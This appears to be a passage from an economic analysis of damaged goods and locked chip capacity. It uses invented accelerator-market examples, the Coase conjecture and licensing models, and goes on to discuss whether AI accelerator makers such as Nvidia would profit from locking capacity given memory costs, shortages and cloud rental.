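By this standard, the 486SX was a better design than a 486 that ran everything 40 percent slower. Losing the coprocessor mattered little to people who only wrote letters but a great deal to people who designed bridges. That difference helps the seller only if the bridge designers were also willing to pay more for the full chip.

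### Who gains and who loses

Introducing the cut-down accelerator is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. High-value buyers get their $500 discounts, the chipmaker gains $200,000, and low-value buyers are no worse off than when they bought nothing.

In the market of 1,000 buyers, the full chip still costs $6,500 after the cut-down version goes on sale, and nobody is worse off. Fifty people who could not afford a full chip now buy the cut-down one, and another 50 prefer it to the full chip they would have bought.

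The result depends on what the chipmaker would have done without the cut-down chip. In the accelerator example, it would have sold full chips at $10,000 and left the low-value buyers out. With 150 low-value buyers instead of 100, the best single price would be $5,000, which earns $4,000 on each of 250 chips, or $1 million. Everyone would get a full chip, and each high-value buyer would be $5,000 better off than without one. Selling two versions earns $1.225 million, so the chipmaker introduces the cut-down chip and raises the price of the full one to $9,500. Each high-value buyer loses $4,500, and the low-value buyers get a worse chip at a price that again leaves them with no gain. Buyers lose $450,000 in total and the chipmaker gains $225,000. The remaining $225,000 is what the locked capacity in 150 chips would have been worth to the low-value buyers.

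The low-value buyers avoid a loss only because the example gives them all the same value. If some of them had valued the full chip at $5,500, they would have gained $500 by buying it at $5,000, and they would lose most or all of that gain when the chipmaker replaced it with the cut-down version. In the example, the cut-down chip reaches people who would otherwise have bought nothing if there are fewer than 125 low-value buyers, but replaces the full chip they would have bought if there are more.

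### Waste and unfairness

Locking capacity wastes value, but it can waste less than selling only full chips. In the original example, low-value buyers go without $150,000 worth of capacity that would cost nothing to supply. Without the cut-down chip, though, they would get no chip at all, and the lost value would be $400,000. In the market with 150 low-value buyers, they would get full chips if there were no cut-down version, so the locked capacity is a pure loss. The chips IBM added to slow down its printer were a further waste because they used up real resources, though presumably not many.

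Fixed costs strengthen the reply. Suppose that designing the accelerator cost $1 million. A chipmaker that could sell only one version would make $900,000 before that cost, so it would not start. With two versions it would make $1.1 million, so it would build the chip and high-value buyers could have it. Robert Crandall, then head of American Airlines, made a similar argument about air fares in a 1998 column, which McAfee (2001) reprints in a draft textbook on business strategy. Crandall argued that discounted passengers subsidized full-fare ones, the opposite of what people often said. Without the money from discounted seats, the airline would have had to raise full fares further, and it could not have run as many flights for business travelers alone. He was defending his own prices, but the argument holds wherever the cheap version sells for more than its marginal cost and does not draw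 too many buyers away from the expensive one.

The other objection is that damaging a product is unfair, and owners of both versions make it. The owner of a cut-down chip has hardware they aren't allowed to use, and the owner of a full chip knows that someone else bought the same hardware for much less. Economists usually answer that both are at least as well off as they would be if the chipmaker sold only the full version at $10,000. That is a good answer to the first owner, but it is a good answer to the second only if the chipmaker would really have charged $10,000. If it would have charged $5,000, the second owner's complaint is justified, because they paid about $4,500 more than they otherwise would have.

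Neither answer deals with resentment, which people can feel even if no one is worse off. Many people dislike paying a seller to remove an obstacle that the seller put there. Resentment lowers what buyers will pay for the weakened version, so it enters McAfee's condition through λ(*v*). If it made the cut-down accelerator worth $300 less to everyone, profit would fall by $30,000, and selling two versions would still easily be more profitable than selling one. The loss would be much larger if resentment also put buyers off the full chip, which earns $850,000 of the $1.1 million.

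### What competition changes

Perfect competition would rule out damaged goods, yet McAfee observes in his textbook draft that competition generally seems to make price discrimination more common. He describes U.S. airlines selling a flexible ticket for perhaps $1,200 and one "damaged with restrictions" for $300. Price discrimination attracts sellers partly because they can offer discounts to a rival's best customers without giving them to their own, but he writes that this is usually a mistake because the rival can do the same.

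A rival that sells only a low-quality product can lead an established seller to introduce a cheap version of its own or to withdraw one it already sells. Justin Johnson and David Myatt analyzed both responses in a 2003 article, under the names "fighting brands" and "product line pruning." A firm prunes its cheap version because a price war over low-quality products would also lower the prices of its better ones.

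*Entry, Product Line Expansion, and Predation*, by Denicolò, Polo and Zanchettin, describes how the Italian ferry company Tourist-Caronte fought a new competitor. Tourist-Caronte had a near-monopoly on the short crossing from Villa San Giovanni to Messina in Sicily. In 1998 Diano began sailing to Messina from Reggio Calabria, a longer trip from a less convenient harbor. A few months later Tourist-Caronte started its own service on Diano's route at Diano's price. The new service was a damaged good, since the longer route was worse for passengers and cost more to run. Tourist-Caronte had not offered this service when it had the strait almost to itself. The Italian competition authority found that the company was trying to drive Diano out, and the finding survived an appeal.

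Denicolò and colleagues argue that the same behavior could have been innocent. In their example, one customer would pay 10 for the good crossing and 5 for the poor one, and another would pay 4 and 2. Both value the poor crossing at half the good one, and the established company has no costs, so a monopolist would sell only the good crossing, to the first customer, and earn 10 rather than the 9 it would earn by offering both.

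Then a rival arrives that can provide only the poor crossing, at a cost of 1.5. If the established company leaves the second customer to the rival, the rival charges 2, and the established company can charge no more than 7 for the good crossing without losing the first customer. To win both customers with the good crossing, it has to cut the price to 3.5, which again earns it 7. If it offers its own poor crossing at 1.5, the rival's cost, it can charge 6.5 for the good one and earn 8 in total. Selling the damaged version would have lost it money as a monopolist, but is now its most profitable choice, even if it expects the rival to stay.

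Whether passengers in general benefit again depends on the alternative. If the company would otherwise have sold the good crossing to everyone, the poor crossing reduces the total gain from 14 to 12. If it would have left the second customer to its less efficient rival, the total rises from 10.5 to 12. Denicolò and colleagues admit that any claim about what the company would have done is likely to be very controversial. They also think the authority used the wrong test, since it compared Tourist-Caronte's prices with average cost even though many of the ships and crews on the longer route would otherwise have been idle. Polo had been the company's economic expert in the case, so the article is better read as a good argument for the defense than as a verdict. Their model at least shows that competition can lead a company to sell a weakened product without any plan to destroy its competitor.

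The 486SX has a similar history. AMD had begun selling a copy of Intel's previous processor, the 386, that ran faster than Intel's own. Intel wanted a cheaper chip to sell to computer makers without giving up its profit margins on the full 486, so it sold a 486 without its coprocessor. This worked because AMD, like Diano, had only the older product to sell. A rival with its own 486 could have sold it with a working coprocessor at the 486SX's price.

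## Why the missing capacity is locked and not removed

An owner of the Pentium G6951 could unlock its extra cache with a code, but an owner of the 486SX who later needed a coprocessor had to buy a second processor. Locking capacity and permanently disabling it separate buyers by what they will pay equally well at the time of sale. When some buyers' needs later change, locked capacity gives the seller something more to sell them, but it also gives every buyer a reason to wait for a better price.

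### What the seller gains

Carmakers now lock many features this way. Jaedeke (2026), in *The Financial Management of Functions on Demand*, a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives the usual business case. If all cars leave the factory with the same parts, the maker has fewer variants to manage and makes more of each part, which lowers its unit cost. This argument is weaker for chips, because a chipmaker that blows fuses to remove capacity also starts from one design. But a lock lets the chipmaker decide later which chips to sell as cheaper versions.

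Suppose a chipmaker expects 200 customers but doesn't know whether 80 or 120 of them will want full chips. If it removes capacity from some chips at the factory before shipping to distributors, it needs 120 of each version to be sure of filling every order, and 40 will be left over. At $1,000 each, those 40 cost $40,000 to make. If it ships locked chips, 200 are enough, because distributors can unlock as many as their customers want.

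The seller can also make a sale years later without shipping anything. According to Jaedeke, Apple charged iPod touch owners $10 to use a Bluetooth radio that was already in the device. Tesla limited the batteries of some cars to 80 percent of their capacity and charged $3,000 for the rest. Car buyers used to be able to choose options only when ordering the car. Jaedeke expects more people to buy an option if they can add it at any time.

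Sellers can also learn from unlocking which customers are growing. When a license works on only one processor, as Intel's did, the vendor can record who bought it and for which machine, and use those records to decide whom to approach about its next model. A vendor that permanently removes the capacity learns nothing more about a customer unless that customer comes back.

### What to charge for unlocking

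In the invented accelerator market, the chipmaker sells full chips to 100 high-value buyers at $9,500 each and locked chips to 100 low-value buyers at $3,500 each. Suppose that soon after the sale, ten of the low-value buyers find new work for their chips and start to value them as high-value buyers do. A full chip is now worth $10,000 to these ten and a locked one $4,000, so they will pay at most $6,000 to unlock theirs.

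The chipmaker can't charge less than $6,000 for unlocking either, because any high-value buyer could buy a locked chip for $3,500 and unlock it at once. If unlocking cost $5,000, they would all do that and pay $8,500 instead of $9,500. The chipmaker would collect $100,000 less from them and $50,000 from the ten buyers who had grown.

The general rule for the unlock price *U* is

full price − locked price ≤ *U* ≤ worth of a full chip − worth of a locked chip,

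with both amounts on the right measured for a buyer who has grown. In the example both sides equal $6,000, because the chipmaker has already pushed the full price as high as the self-selection constraint allows. With the full chip at $9,000, any unlock price from $5,500 to $6,000 would work. If the ten buyers had grown only enough to value unlocking at $4,000, no price would fit, and the chipmaker would do better to leave their chips locked.

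According to TechSpot's *What is the future of upgrades?*, Tesla once charged $2,500 for its Autopilot driving software on a new car and $3,000 if the owner added it later. If the later price had been lower, buyers would have had little reason to buy the software with the car.

At $6,000 each, the ten buyers bring in $60,000, or an average of $600 for each of the 100 locked chips. The lock is profitable only if it costs less than $600 per chip.

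The $600 is new income only if these buyers would not otherwise have bought another chip, and they would not have bought one at $9,500. Each needs one chip and already owns one worth $4,000 to them, so replacing it with a full chip would add $6,000 in value, less than its price. But if a buyer has enough work to fill a second chip, unlocking the first might meet enough of that demand to lose the chipmaker a sale that earns $8,500.

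A chipmaker could also serve the ten buyers without a lock. It could let owners of permanently cut-down chips trade them in and pay $6,000 for a full one, and it would earn $5,000 per trade after the cost of the new chip. Compared with this offer, the lock is worth only $1,000 per upgrade, or $100 per locked chip, plus the shipping and downtime it avoids.

### What the lock costs

Locking has engineering costs, since the seller has to keep owners from opening the lock themselves and run a system that issues licenses. It also uses up good chips, as it did with the G6951. If the chipmaker could have filled 30 of its 100 cheap orders with salvaged chips that it would otherwise scrap, locking forces it to make 30 more good ones for $30,000. Spread over the 100 orders, that is $300 each, or half of the $600.

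Byrne's editorial for the analysis firm TechInsights, *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It*, predicted that administrative overhead would make Intel On Demand fade away. Byrne reasoned that small buyers would not bear the cost, while large ones could spread it over many servers but didn't need to upgrade later. Intel does seem to have dropped the program, though that doesn't confirm that overhead was the reason. Tom's Hardware put more weight on customers' complaint that they were paying twice for the same silicon.

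Experiments on consumers support that complaint. Copenhagen Business School's *On-Demand Features* summarizes two experiments in which people accepted paying later for software features but thought it unfair to pay for hardware already in the product, and were less inclined to buy it. In experiments described by SERVSIG, a network of researchers on services, people would pay less for such an upgrade and felt less loyal to the company, though the effect was weaker when the company did the upgrade itself. Companies buying server chips may care less about fairness than people buying gadgets, but if annoyance made the ten growing buyers willing to pay only $5,000, the lock would bring in at most $500 per chip.

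An unlock is worth less the later a buyer needs it. Suppose an accelerator lasts four years and yields its value evenly, so that unlocking is worth $1,500 a year to a high-value buyer. A buyer who grows after two years will pay $3,000, not $6,000. The chipmaker can lower the unlock price by $1,500 for each year of the chip's age without giving high-value buyers a reason to wait, because they would lose $1,500 worth of capacity each year. But if all ten buyers grow at the two-year mark, the lock earns only $300 per chip.

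### Buyers who wait for a price cut

So far the chipmaker has kept to its prices. Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, argued that a monopolist selling a long-lasting product has trouble doing that. *The Leasing Monopolist* (Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1990) explains his argument with two groups of customers, both of which exist in the accelerator market.

Suppose the chipmaker sells only full chips, at $10,000. The 100 high-value buyers buy and leave the market. The other 100 would pay $5,000 each, so the chipmaker can now earn another $400,000 by cutting its price. The high-value buyers expect this, so they wait. If they lose little by waiting, the chipmaker has to sell to everyone at $5,000 from the start, and it earns $800,000 instead of $900,000. If some buyers value the product at barely more than its marginal cost, Coase expected the opening price to fall almost to marginal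 cost and the monopoly profit to disappear. Economists call this prediction the Coase conjecture.

Selling a permanently damaged version can stop high-value buyers from waiting for a price cut. If low-value buyers take a cut-down chip at $3,500 right away, none are left waiting for a cheaper full chip, so high-value buyers have no reason to expect its price to fall. Hahn (2002), in *Damaged Durable Goods*, finds that this gives a seller of durable goods an extra reason to damage them, beyond price discrimination. It also makes the damage more likely to reduce welfare, because low-value buyers take the poor version early instead of waiting to buy the full one at a lower price.

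But a reversible lock lets buyers of the locked chip return to the market. In *Damaged Durable Goods, Upgrades, and the Coase Conjecture*, Basak finds that selling a worse version works as a commitment only if its owners cannot buy again. If they can upgrade, the Coase conjecture holds regardless of the model's other details.

In the example, once everyone has bought a chip, the chipmaker can collect $150,000 by cutting the unlock price from $6,000 to $1,500, which is what each low-value owner would pay. High-value buyers who expect that cut soon will buy locked chips and wait, paying $5,000 in all. To sell them full chips, the chipmaker has to match that price, and its profit drops from $1.1 million to $800,000. If they expect the cut to take a year, the chipmaker can charge them $6,125 and earn $875,000. Either way, it loses far more than the $60,000 it hoped to make from buyers who grow.

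Owners of permanently cut-down chips could also come back for more capacity, but the chipmaker would have to make each of them a new chip. A new chip costs $1,000 to make and is worth $1,500 more to a low-value owner than the cut-down one, so the gain is $500 at first and falls to zero after 16 months. Unlocking a chip costs almost nothing, so the chipmaker is tempted to sell unlocks for as long as the chip lasts.

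*Differentiated Durable Goods Monopoly* (Nava and Schiraldi, 2018) shows that when owners can come back, the seller stops being tempted to cut prices only once everyone has bought some version and moving any of them to another would cost more than they would pay for the change. *Dynamic Monopoly Pricing With Multiple Varieties* (Buehler and Eschenbaum, 2021) studies a seller with no marginal cost, which is close to the case of an unlock code. That seller keeps cutting prices as long as it can move buyers to something they value more, even when only owners of the basic version can buy the upgrade. *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs* (Kahn, 1986) finds that Coase's result holds in full only when marginal cost is constant. Rising costs slow the sales of a factory running near its limit, but a server that issues license files has no such limit.

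These models make the seller's problem harder than it is in real markets. Basak assumes a product that lasts forever, while an accelerator is out of date in a few years, and Nava and Schiraldi say that both depreciation and the arrival of new buyers ease the problem. They also mention best-price provisions, which promise earlier customers a refund if the price later falls. With such a promise, if the chipmaker lowered the unlock price to $1,500 to gain $150,000, it would owe 100 high-value buyers $4,500 each, or $450,000 in total. A seller could also rely on a reputation for never discounting, as most presumably do.

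### Renting the capacity

Coase's own remedy was to lease the product. As Wiley and colleagues explain, customers who lease stay in the market, so a seller that cuts its price also earns less from them. Bulow's *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (1982) turned the argument into a two-period model, which later writers treat as the classic case for renting.

A chipmaker can get the same effect without keeping ownership of its chips. Suppose it sells locked accelerators for $3,500 and one-year licenses to unlock them for $1,500 each. High-value buyers still pay $9,500 over four years. A year's license is worth $375 to a low-value buyer, but cutting the fee to that level would gain the chipmaker $37,500 a year from low-value buyers and lose it $112,500 from high-value ones. High-value buyers have to renew every year, so the chipmaker faces the same choice each time and buyers have no reason to expect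 a cut.

A time-limited license therefore turns the sale back into a lease, because the customer owns the chip but rents part of its capacity. Coase had also suggested two other remedies, making the product less durable and promising to buy it back at a fixed price. An expiring license does the first of these.

This protection weakens if the seller can charge different customers different fees. A chipmaker that knows which chips have never had a license could offer a one-year license for $375 only to the owners of those chips, and high-value buyers might then delay buying a license to get that price. In Buehler and Eschenbaum's model, where prices depend on what each buyer has bought before, the prices of two rented versions also fall over time. So the information about past purchases that makes a lock attractive to a seller also makes it harder to keep the price from falling.

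Distribution further complicates the choice between selling and renting. *Marketing Channels and the Durable Goods Monopolist* finds, for a simple linear demand curve, that a maker who depends on intermediaries does better when they sell the product than when they rent it out. Byrne notes that customers bought On Demand features through the company that had supplied their server, so Intel was in roughly that position.

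It is hard to tell from history how often companies have leased for Coase's reason. United Shoe Machinery, which had more than 75 percent of its market, offered 178 of its 342 machine types, including the most important ones, only on lease until a US court condemned the practice in 1953. Richard Posner later suggested that the company might have been trying to escape Coase's problem. Wiley and colleagues disagree. They think most of its conduct was efficient, and that Coase's problem is real but not worth the courts' attention.

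### Perpetual, subscription and pay-per-use licenses

Commercial licenses come in three common forms. The prices in the table continue the invented example, and the hourly price is based on a high-value buyer using the extra capacity 6,000 hours a year.

| | Perpetual | Subscription | Pay-per-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $6,000 once | $1,500 a year | 25 cents an hour |
| Who loses if the buyer's need fades | The buyer, who has already paid | The seller, from the next renewal | The seller, at once |
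| What happens at the end | The license lasts as long as the chip | The capacity goes dormant until the buyer renews | The capacity goes dormant when prepaid hours run out or a bill goes unpaid |
| What the seller can take back | Nothing, if it keeps to the terms | The capacity, by not renewing | The capacity, by refusing more hours |

The forms suit different buyers. Someone who needs the full chip for one year out of four gets $1,500 of value from unlocking it and will never pay $6,000, but might take a subscription. Someone who needs it for 500 hours gets $125 of value and will buy only by the hour. Pay-per-use therefore reaches the most customers, but it gives each of them a reason to leave the capacity idle, even though running it costs the seller nothing. It also requires a meter that the seller trusts and a way to collect the readings. The studies summarized by Copenhagen Business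 School found that people viewed a flat rate more favorably.

A perpetual license protects the buyer from later price rises. A company that has built its software around a subscribed feature may have to accept whatever fee the seller asks at renewal, so a careful buyer will want the contract to cap that fee. The seller gets its money sooner from a perpetual license, but once it has sold one to every high-value buyer, it faces Coase's problem again.

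Free licenses also expire. According to Jaedeke, the motorcycle maker KTM switches on all the installed electronics for the first 1,500 kilometers, after which owners keep only the functions they pay for. The practice drew angry reactions on social media. Tesla once gave owners in Florida extra battery range and soon withdrew it, and TechSpot's writer assumed many were frustrated even though the company had meant well. People seem to mind losing a capability they have used more than never having had it, so a seller that takes capacity back should expect complaints.

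### Spares, faults and unfinished software

Not every working part that is switched off is dormant capacity. Suppose a processor contains 34 working cores, sells as a 32-core model and switches on a spare whenever a core fails. The spares are not dormant capacity, because the owner needs no permission from the seller to use one and never has more than the 32 cores they paid for. They would be dormant capacity if the maker also sold a license to run all 34 at once, but a buyer of that license would give up the spares.

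A defective core is not dormant capacity. A core that runs reliably only at a lower speed than the others is harder to classify, but it counts as dormant capacity if the seller would be willing to enable it at that speed and guarantee it.

Working parts can also fail while they are locked. Jaedeke asks who pays when a car has a defect in a feature the owner never activated. If a locked headlight function breaks and makes the car unsafe to drive, the owner may have to pay for the repair. A broken block in a locked accelerator would probably do the owner no harm, but the seller could no longer sell it, so it would need to test a block before charging for it.

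Sometimes the circuitry is ready before the software that drives it, so the seller ships the chip with that block switched off and enables it in an update a year later. The block is dormant capacity if the hardware works, though nobody may know for certain until the software exists. The chip is not a damaged good, because the seller would have to spend money to offer anything better, and no customer could buy the feature at any price. A definition from marketing researchers, quoted by Jaedeke, covers only features that the seller has "deliberately restricted," which would exclude this case. But if the seller finishes the software and still keeps the block off until the owner pays, it is restricting the feature deliberately.

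## Whether makers of AI accelerators would gain from locked capacity

The accelerator market in the examples has one seller, customers who can't share chips with one another, and a factory that can make as many chips as the seller wants. Locking is profitable in the examples largely because of those assumptions. In late 2026 the real market comes close to having one seller, but chips are scarce, and customers routinely share them through cloud companies.

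### Market power

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI accelerators, charges far more for them than they cost to make. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the goods it sold but before research and overheads, was 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It was 75.0 percent in each of the previous two quarters, according to Nvidia's own results.

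Those figures cover everything the company sells, but outsiders have to rely on estimates for a single accelerator. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* that the B200 has a margin of around 80 percent, based on a reported price of $30,000 to $40,000. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which preceded its newest, Rubin. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's actual margin on the B200 is probably lower, because most are sold inside larger systems that likely have lower margins.

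Nvidia therefore has the market power that price discrimination requires, but it may have simpler ways to profit from it. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told investors in November that demand was "far exceeding supply," according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. If customers want more chips at the current price than Nvidia can deliver, Nvidia could charge more. Its price is low partly because it honored orders taken at older prices while its costs rose, and it plans new prices for its next fiscal year. Suppose the chipmaker in the example had been selling its 100 full chips for $8,000 each to a queue of high-value buyers. Raising the price to $10,000 would bring in another $200,000, as much as adding a locked version does, and the chipmaker would not have to design a lock.

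### Two weak chips for one strong one

In the October quarter, Nvidia's largest cloud customers, which it calls hyperscale customers, spent $60.1 billion on its data center products, and a mixed group of AI cloud companies, manufacturers and other businesses spent $47.5 billion. Some of these customers would surely pay much more for a chip than others. But McAfee's condition also requires that the buyers who would pay the most for a full chip lose a larger share of its value than other buyers do when the seller cuts it down.

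It is doubtful that chipmakers would gain from a general cut in speed, because companies training large AI models spread the work over thousands of chips and can often make up for weaker chips by buying more. Suppose a cut-down accelerator does half the work of a full one, and high-value buyers run so many chips that they value two cut-down ones the same as one full one. Two cut-down chips cost $7,000, so the chipmaker can charge no more than that for the full chip. It then earns $850,000 from selling both versions, compared with $900,000 from selling only full chips at $10,000. Mussa and Rosen warned about this trade of quality against quantity.

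The calculation leaves out the cost of the power, cooling, network connection and server space that the second chip needs. If these cost the buyer more than $500, the chipmaker can charge more than $7,500 for the full chip, and selling both versions is again the better choice.

In large data centers, the equipment around each accelerator costs much more than that. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* cites Morgan Stanley estimates of about $7.8 million for a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators and $55,000 for each accelerator. The accelerators total about $4 million, so the rest of the rack costs more than $50,000 per accelerator. A customer who filled the rack with half-locked chips would still have to pay for nearly all of that other equipment.

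The overhead each chip carries in a rack should keep the largest buyers from trading down to locked chips, but it also makes those chips a poor bargain for smaller buyers who need the same rack. A locked tier would therefore have a better chance in small servers, where each chip carries less overhead. A lock aimed at one kind of work might separate buyers better than a general cut in speed.

### What it costs to leave parts idle

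When Intel locked a few blocks of a Xeon, only a small area of silicon sat idle. An AI accelerator costs more to make, and most of that cost is outside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to make, of which the two pieces of silicon that do the calculating account for about $900. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, costs $2,900. Joining the processor and memory into one package costs another $1,100. Units that fail at that stage add about $1,000 (the range is $420 to $1,700), because nobody can recover the processor or the memory from a failed package.

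Locking half the B200's calculating circuitry would therefore leave only about $450 worth of silicon idle. Locking half its memory would idle about $1,450 worth, but the chipmaker could save that money by fitting less memory instead.

Epoch AI estimated that memory's share of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on components for their own AI chips rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. The end-of-2025 figure could be as low as 54 percent or as high as 73 percent if every cost in the estimate were off in the least favorable direction. In August 2026 Kress spoke of "extreme pricing conditions" in the memory market, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'; Sees Margins Falling To 71%* (2026).

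Analysts disagree about how extreme memory prices are. BofA's analysts put Rubin's memory at about $18.40 a gigabyte, according to *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT. A month earlier, Bernstein's analysts expected the price to triple to $53 (Zafar, 2026, *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*). A Rubin carries 288 gigabytes, so its memory would cost about $5,300 on the first estimate and $15,300 on the second.

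In the invented market, selling two versions stops being worthwhile when a chip costs more than $3,000 to make, or 30 percent of the $10,000 price. Other numbers would give a different threshold, so this one is only a rough guide. The B200's cost is well below it, at 16 to 21 percent of its price. For a Rubin at $55,000, memory alone would be 10 percent of the price on BofA's figure and 28 percent on Bernstein's, which is just under the threshold before counting the rest of the chip. Bernstein expected Nvidia to pass the increase on to customers, and a higher price would lower that percentage.

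Nvidia already seems to be economizing on memory. It reportedly plans to build its next accelerator, Rubin Ultra, with memory stacks eight layers high instead of twelve (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). If Nvidia is cutting memory to save money, it has little reason to ship memory that customers can't use.

### Why a shortage favors full chips

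At the end of October 2026, Nvidia had committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that most of the increase was for memory over several years. Nvidia was also signing up new packaging suppliers and was prepared to pay some suppliers in advance so they could expand faster. Demand still exceeded what it could deliver.

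The example shows how limited supply can remove the gain from locking. If the chipmaker sells only full chips at $10,000, it makes a profit of $900,000 on 100 of them and has no buyers for more at that price. Adding the locked version lowers the price of a full chip to $9,500, which reduces the profit on those 100 chips by $50,000. Each locked chip earns $2,500, so the chipmaker gains only if it can supply more than 20 of them.

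| Chips the factory can make | Profit from full chips only | Profit from 100 full chips and the rest locked |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | $900,000 | $875,000 |
| 120 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| 150 | $900,000 | $975,000 |
| 200 | $900,000 | $1,100,000 |

With fewer than 120 chips, the chipmaker does better without a locked version. With fewer than 100, locking leaves it much worse off, because each locked chip sold for $3,500 replaces a full one that a high-value buyer would have bought for $10,000.

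The market of 1,000 buyers with evenly spread values also has a threshold, at 500 chips. Under McAfee's rule, the 500 buyers who value full chips most get them, because up to that point one more full chip adds more revenue than one more cut-down chip. A factory that could make only 500 chips would therefore sell no cut-down ones.

A shortage of parts works like a higher manufacturing cost, because making a locked chip means giving up what the same memory and packaging would have earned in a chip sold at full capacity. As long as the shortage lasts, a chipmaker would earn nothing from locks, so locks couldn't help pay for the security parts of an operating license.

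Faulty chips are an exception. Epoch AI assumed that only 40 to 70 percent of the B200's large silicon dies come out usable. A shortage gives the maker more reason to sell the salvageable rejects as lower models, but those fill the cheap tier without creating dormant capacity.

A glut would change the calculation in a way that depends on its cause. If the factories caught up and the chipmaker could make all 200 chips, locking would pay as it did before. It would pay even better if the chipmaker had already paid for all 200 chips' components. Selling the two versions would then bring in $1.3 million, while selling full chips at either $10,000 or $5,000 would bring in $1 million, so the advantage of locking would grow from $200,000 to $300,000. Nvidia could end up in a similar position, since it has agreed to take $203 billion of supplies in its fiscal year 2028 alone.

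A glut caused by falling demand could instead remove the motive to lock chips. If half the high-value buyers lost their best uses for the chip and came to value it as the low-value buyers do, selling two versions would bring in $1 million, the same as selling a full chip to everyone at $5,000. If demand fell any further, the single low price would bring in more, and no one would get a locked chip.

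### Renting the whole chip by the hour

The low-value buyers in the example would pay $5,000 for a full chip, perhaps because each has only enough work to use it half the time. If so, two of them could share one chip and together pay up to $10,000 for it. Cloud companies organize this kind of sharing by buying accelerators and renting them out by the hour.

If the cloud company had no costs of its own, it would buy 50 full chips at $10,000 each to serve the 100 low-value customers. The chipmaker would sell 150 full chips and earn $1.35 million, compared with $1.1 million from selling the two versions. That is also more than the $1.3 million it would earn from perfect price discrimination, because it would make 50 fewer chips. In reality, the cloud company has to pay for buildings and power and make a profit. If it needed $1,000 per chip for that, the chipmaker could charge everyone $9,000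 and still earn $1.2 million. Locking would earn the chipmaker more only if the cloud company needed more than about $1,670 per chip.

Renting also makes better use of the scarce parts. A locked accelerator contains a full set of memory but does less with it, while a rented one can run at full capacity around the clock for one customer after another. Since 2020, Nvidia has sold data center chips that can be split into as many as seven separate sections, so a cloud company can rent out a fraction of a chip to a customer who doesn't need all of it.

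For a customer who only occasionally needs extra capacity, even the pay-per-use license has trouble competing with renting a full chip from a cloud company. In the invented example, the license costs 25 cents an hour, so 500 hours cost $125, but the customer must first buy the locked chip for $3,500. A cloud company that buys a full chip for $10,000 and runs it 6,000 hours a year for four years spends about 42 cents an hour on the chip, before its other expenses. Renting that chip for 500 hours would therefore cost roughly $210 plus those expenses, and the customer would not own a chip afterward.

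The remaining buyers for a locked chip are those who can't or won't rent, such as companies that must keep data on their own premises or governments that keep their machines off the internet. Some of them would pay a high price for full capacity, which makes them an awkward target for a cheap version.

Nvidia has found ways to profit directly from rental. Its quarterly report to US regulators (Nvidia, 2026) describes agreements under which AI cloud companies buy its equipment and it commits to renting back some of the capacity. The cloud companies can withdraw that capacity whenever an outside customer offers more, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers take it up. If certain conditions hold, Nvidia also gets a share of the rental revenue. By October these agreements came to as much as $32 billion, though Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) notes that this is a maximum and that the deals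 depend on the cloud companies raising money and getting the equipment running. Sharing the rent brings Nvidia more money from the chips that earn more, which is also the aim of versioning, but it leaves the whole chip in use.

### Customers large enough to negotiate

In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue. In the following quarter the top three accounted for 14, 11 and 11 percent, according to Libnanews. These customers may be server builders who pass the equipment on, so the figures don't measure how much the largest users buy. The hyperscale group, which contains only the largest operators, is a better guide and accounts for 56 percent of Nvidia's data center sales.

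Versioning is of little use in selling to the largest cloud operators, because Nvidia knows who they are and roughly what they use its chips for, and can negotiate a price with each of them. This is direct price discrimination, which doesn't require a damaged product.

Large customers could also bargain over the price of unlocking. Both sides know that unlocking costs the seller almost nothing, so a seller that turns down a low offer for 50,000 upgrades gives up revenue that would have been almost all profit. Byrne remarked that large buyers of Intel's processors had no need to upgrade later. The same is probably true of large buyers of accelerators, since an operator that fills a data center with them intends to use them all from the start.

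Some of these customers, including Google and Amazon, also design their own chips, which is why Epoch AI counts them alongside Nvidia and AMD. Suppose the high-value buyers in the example could make an equally good chip for $8,000. The chipmaker could then charge them no more than $8,000, leaving each of them $2,000 better off. That is more than the $500 needed to keep them from buying the locked version, so the chipmaker could sell locked chips without giving them a further discount. Locked chips would then add to profit starting with the 101st chip instead of the 121st. Competition for high-value buyers can therefore strengthen the case for a locked tier, much as it did for the Italian ferry company.

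That holds only if the customers don't rent their chips to others. Google and Amazon do, including to the smaller buyers a locked tier would be for. A low-value buyer who can get a rival's full chip for the price of Nvidia's locked one will take the full chip.

When an analyst asked in November whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its share against such chips, Kress largely avoided the question, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's contracts are better evidence of how it competes for large customers. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data center campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions. A company that guarantees that much to keep a customer is unlikely to risk annoying it with locked parts.

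### How accelerator makers sort buyers now

Nvidia separates its customers by how much they will pay, mostly without locking capacity. It sells GeForce cards for games, RTX cards for workstations, and accelerators for data centers. GeForce and RTX workstation cards often use the same silicon, though the workstation cards usually have more memory. The leading data center accelerators use different silicon and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so they cost more to make than GeForce or RTX cards.

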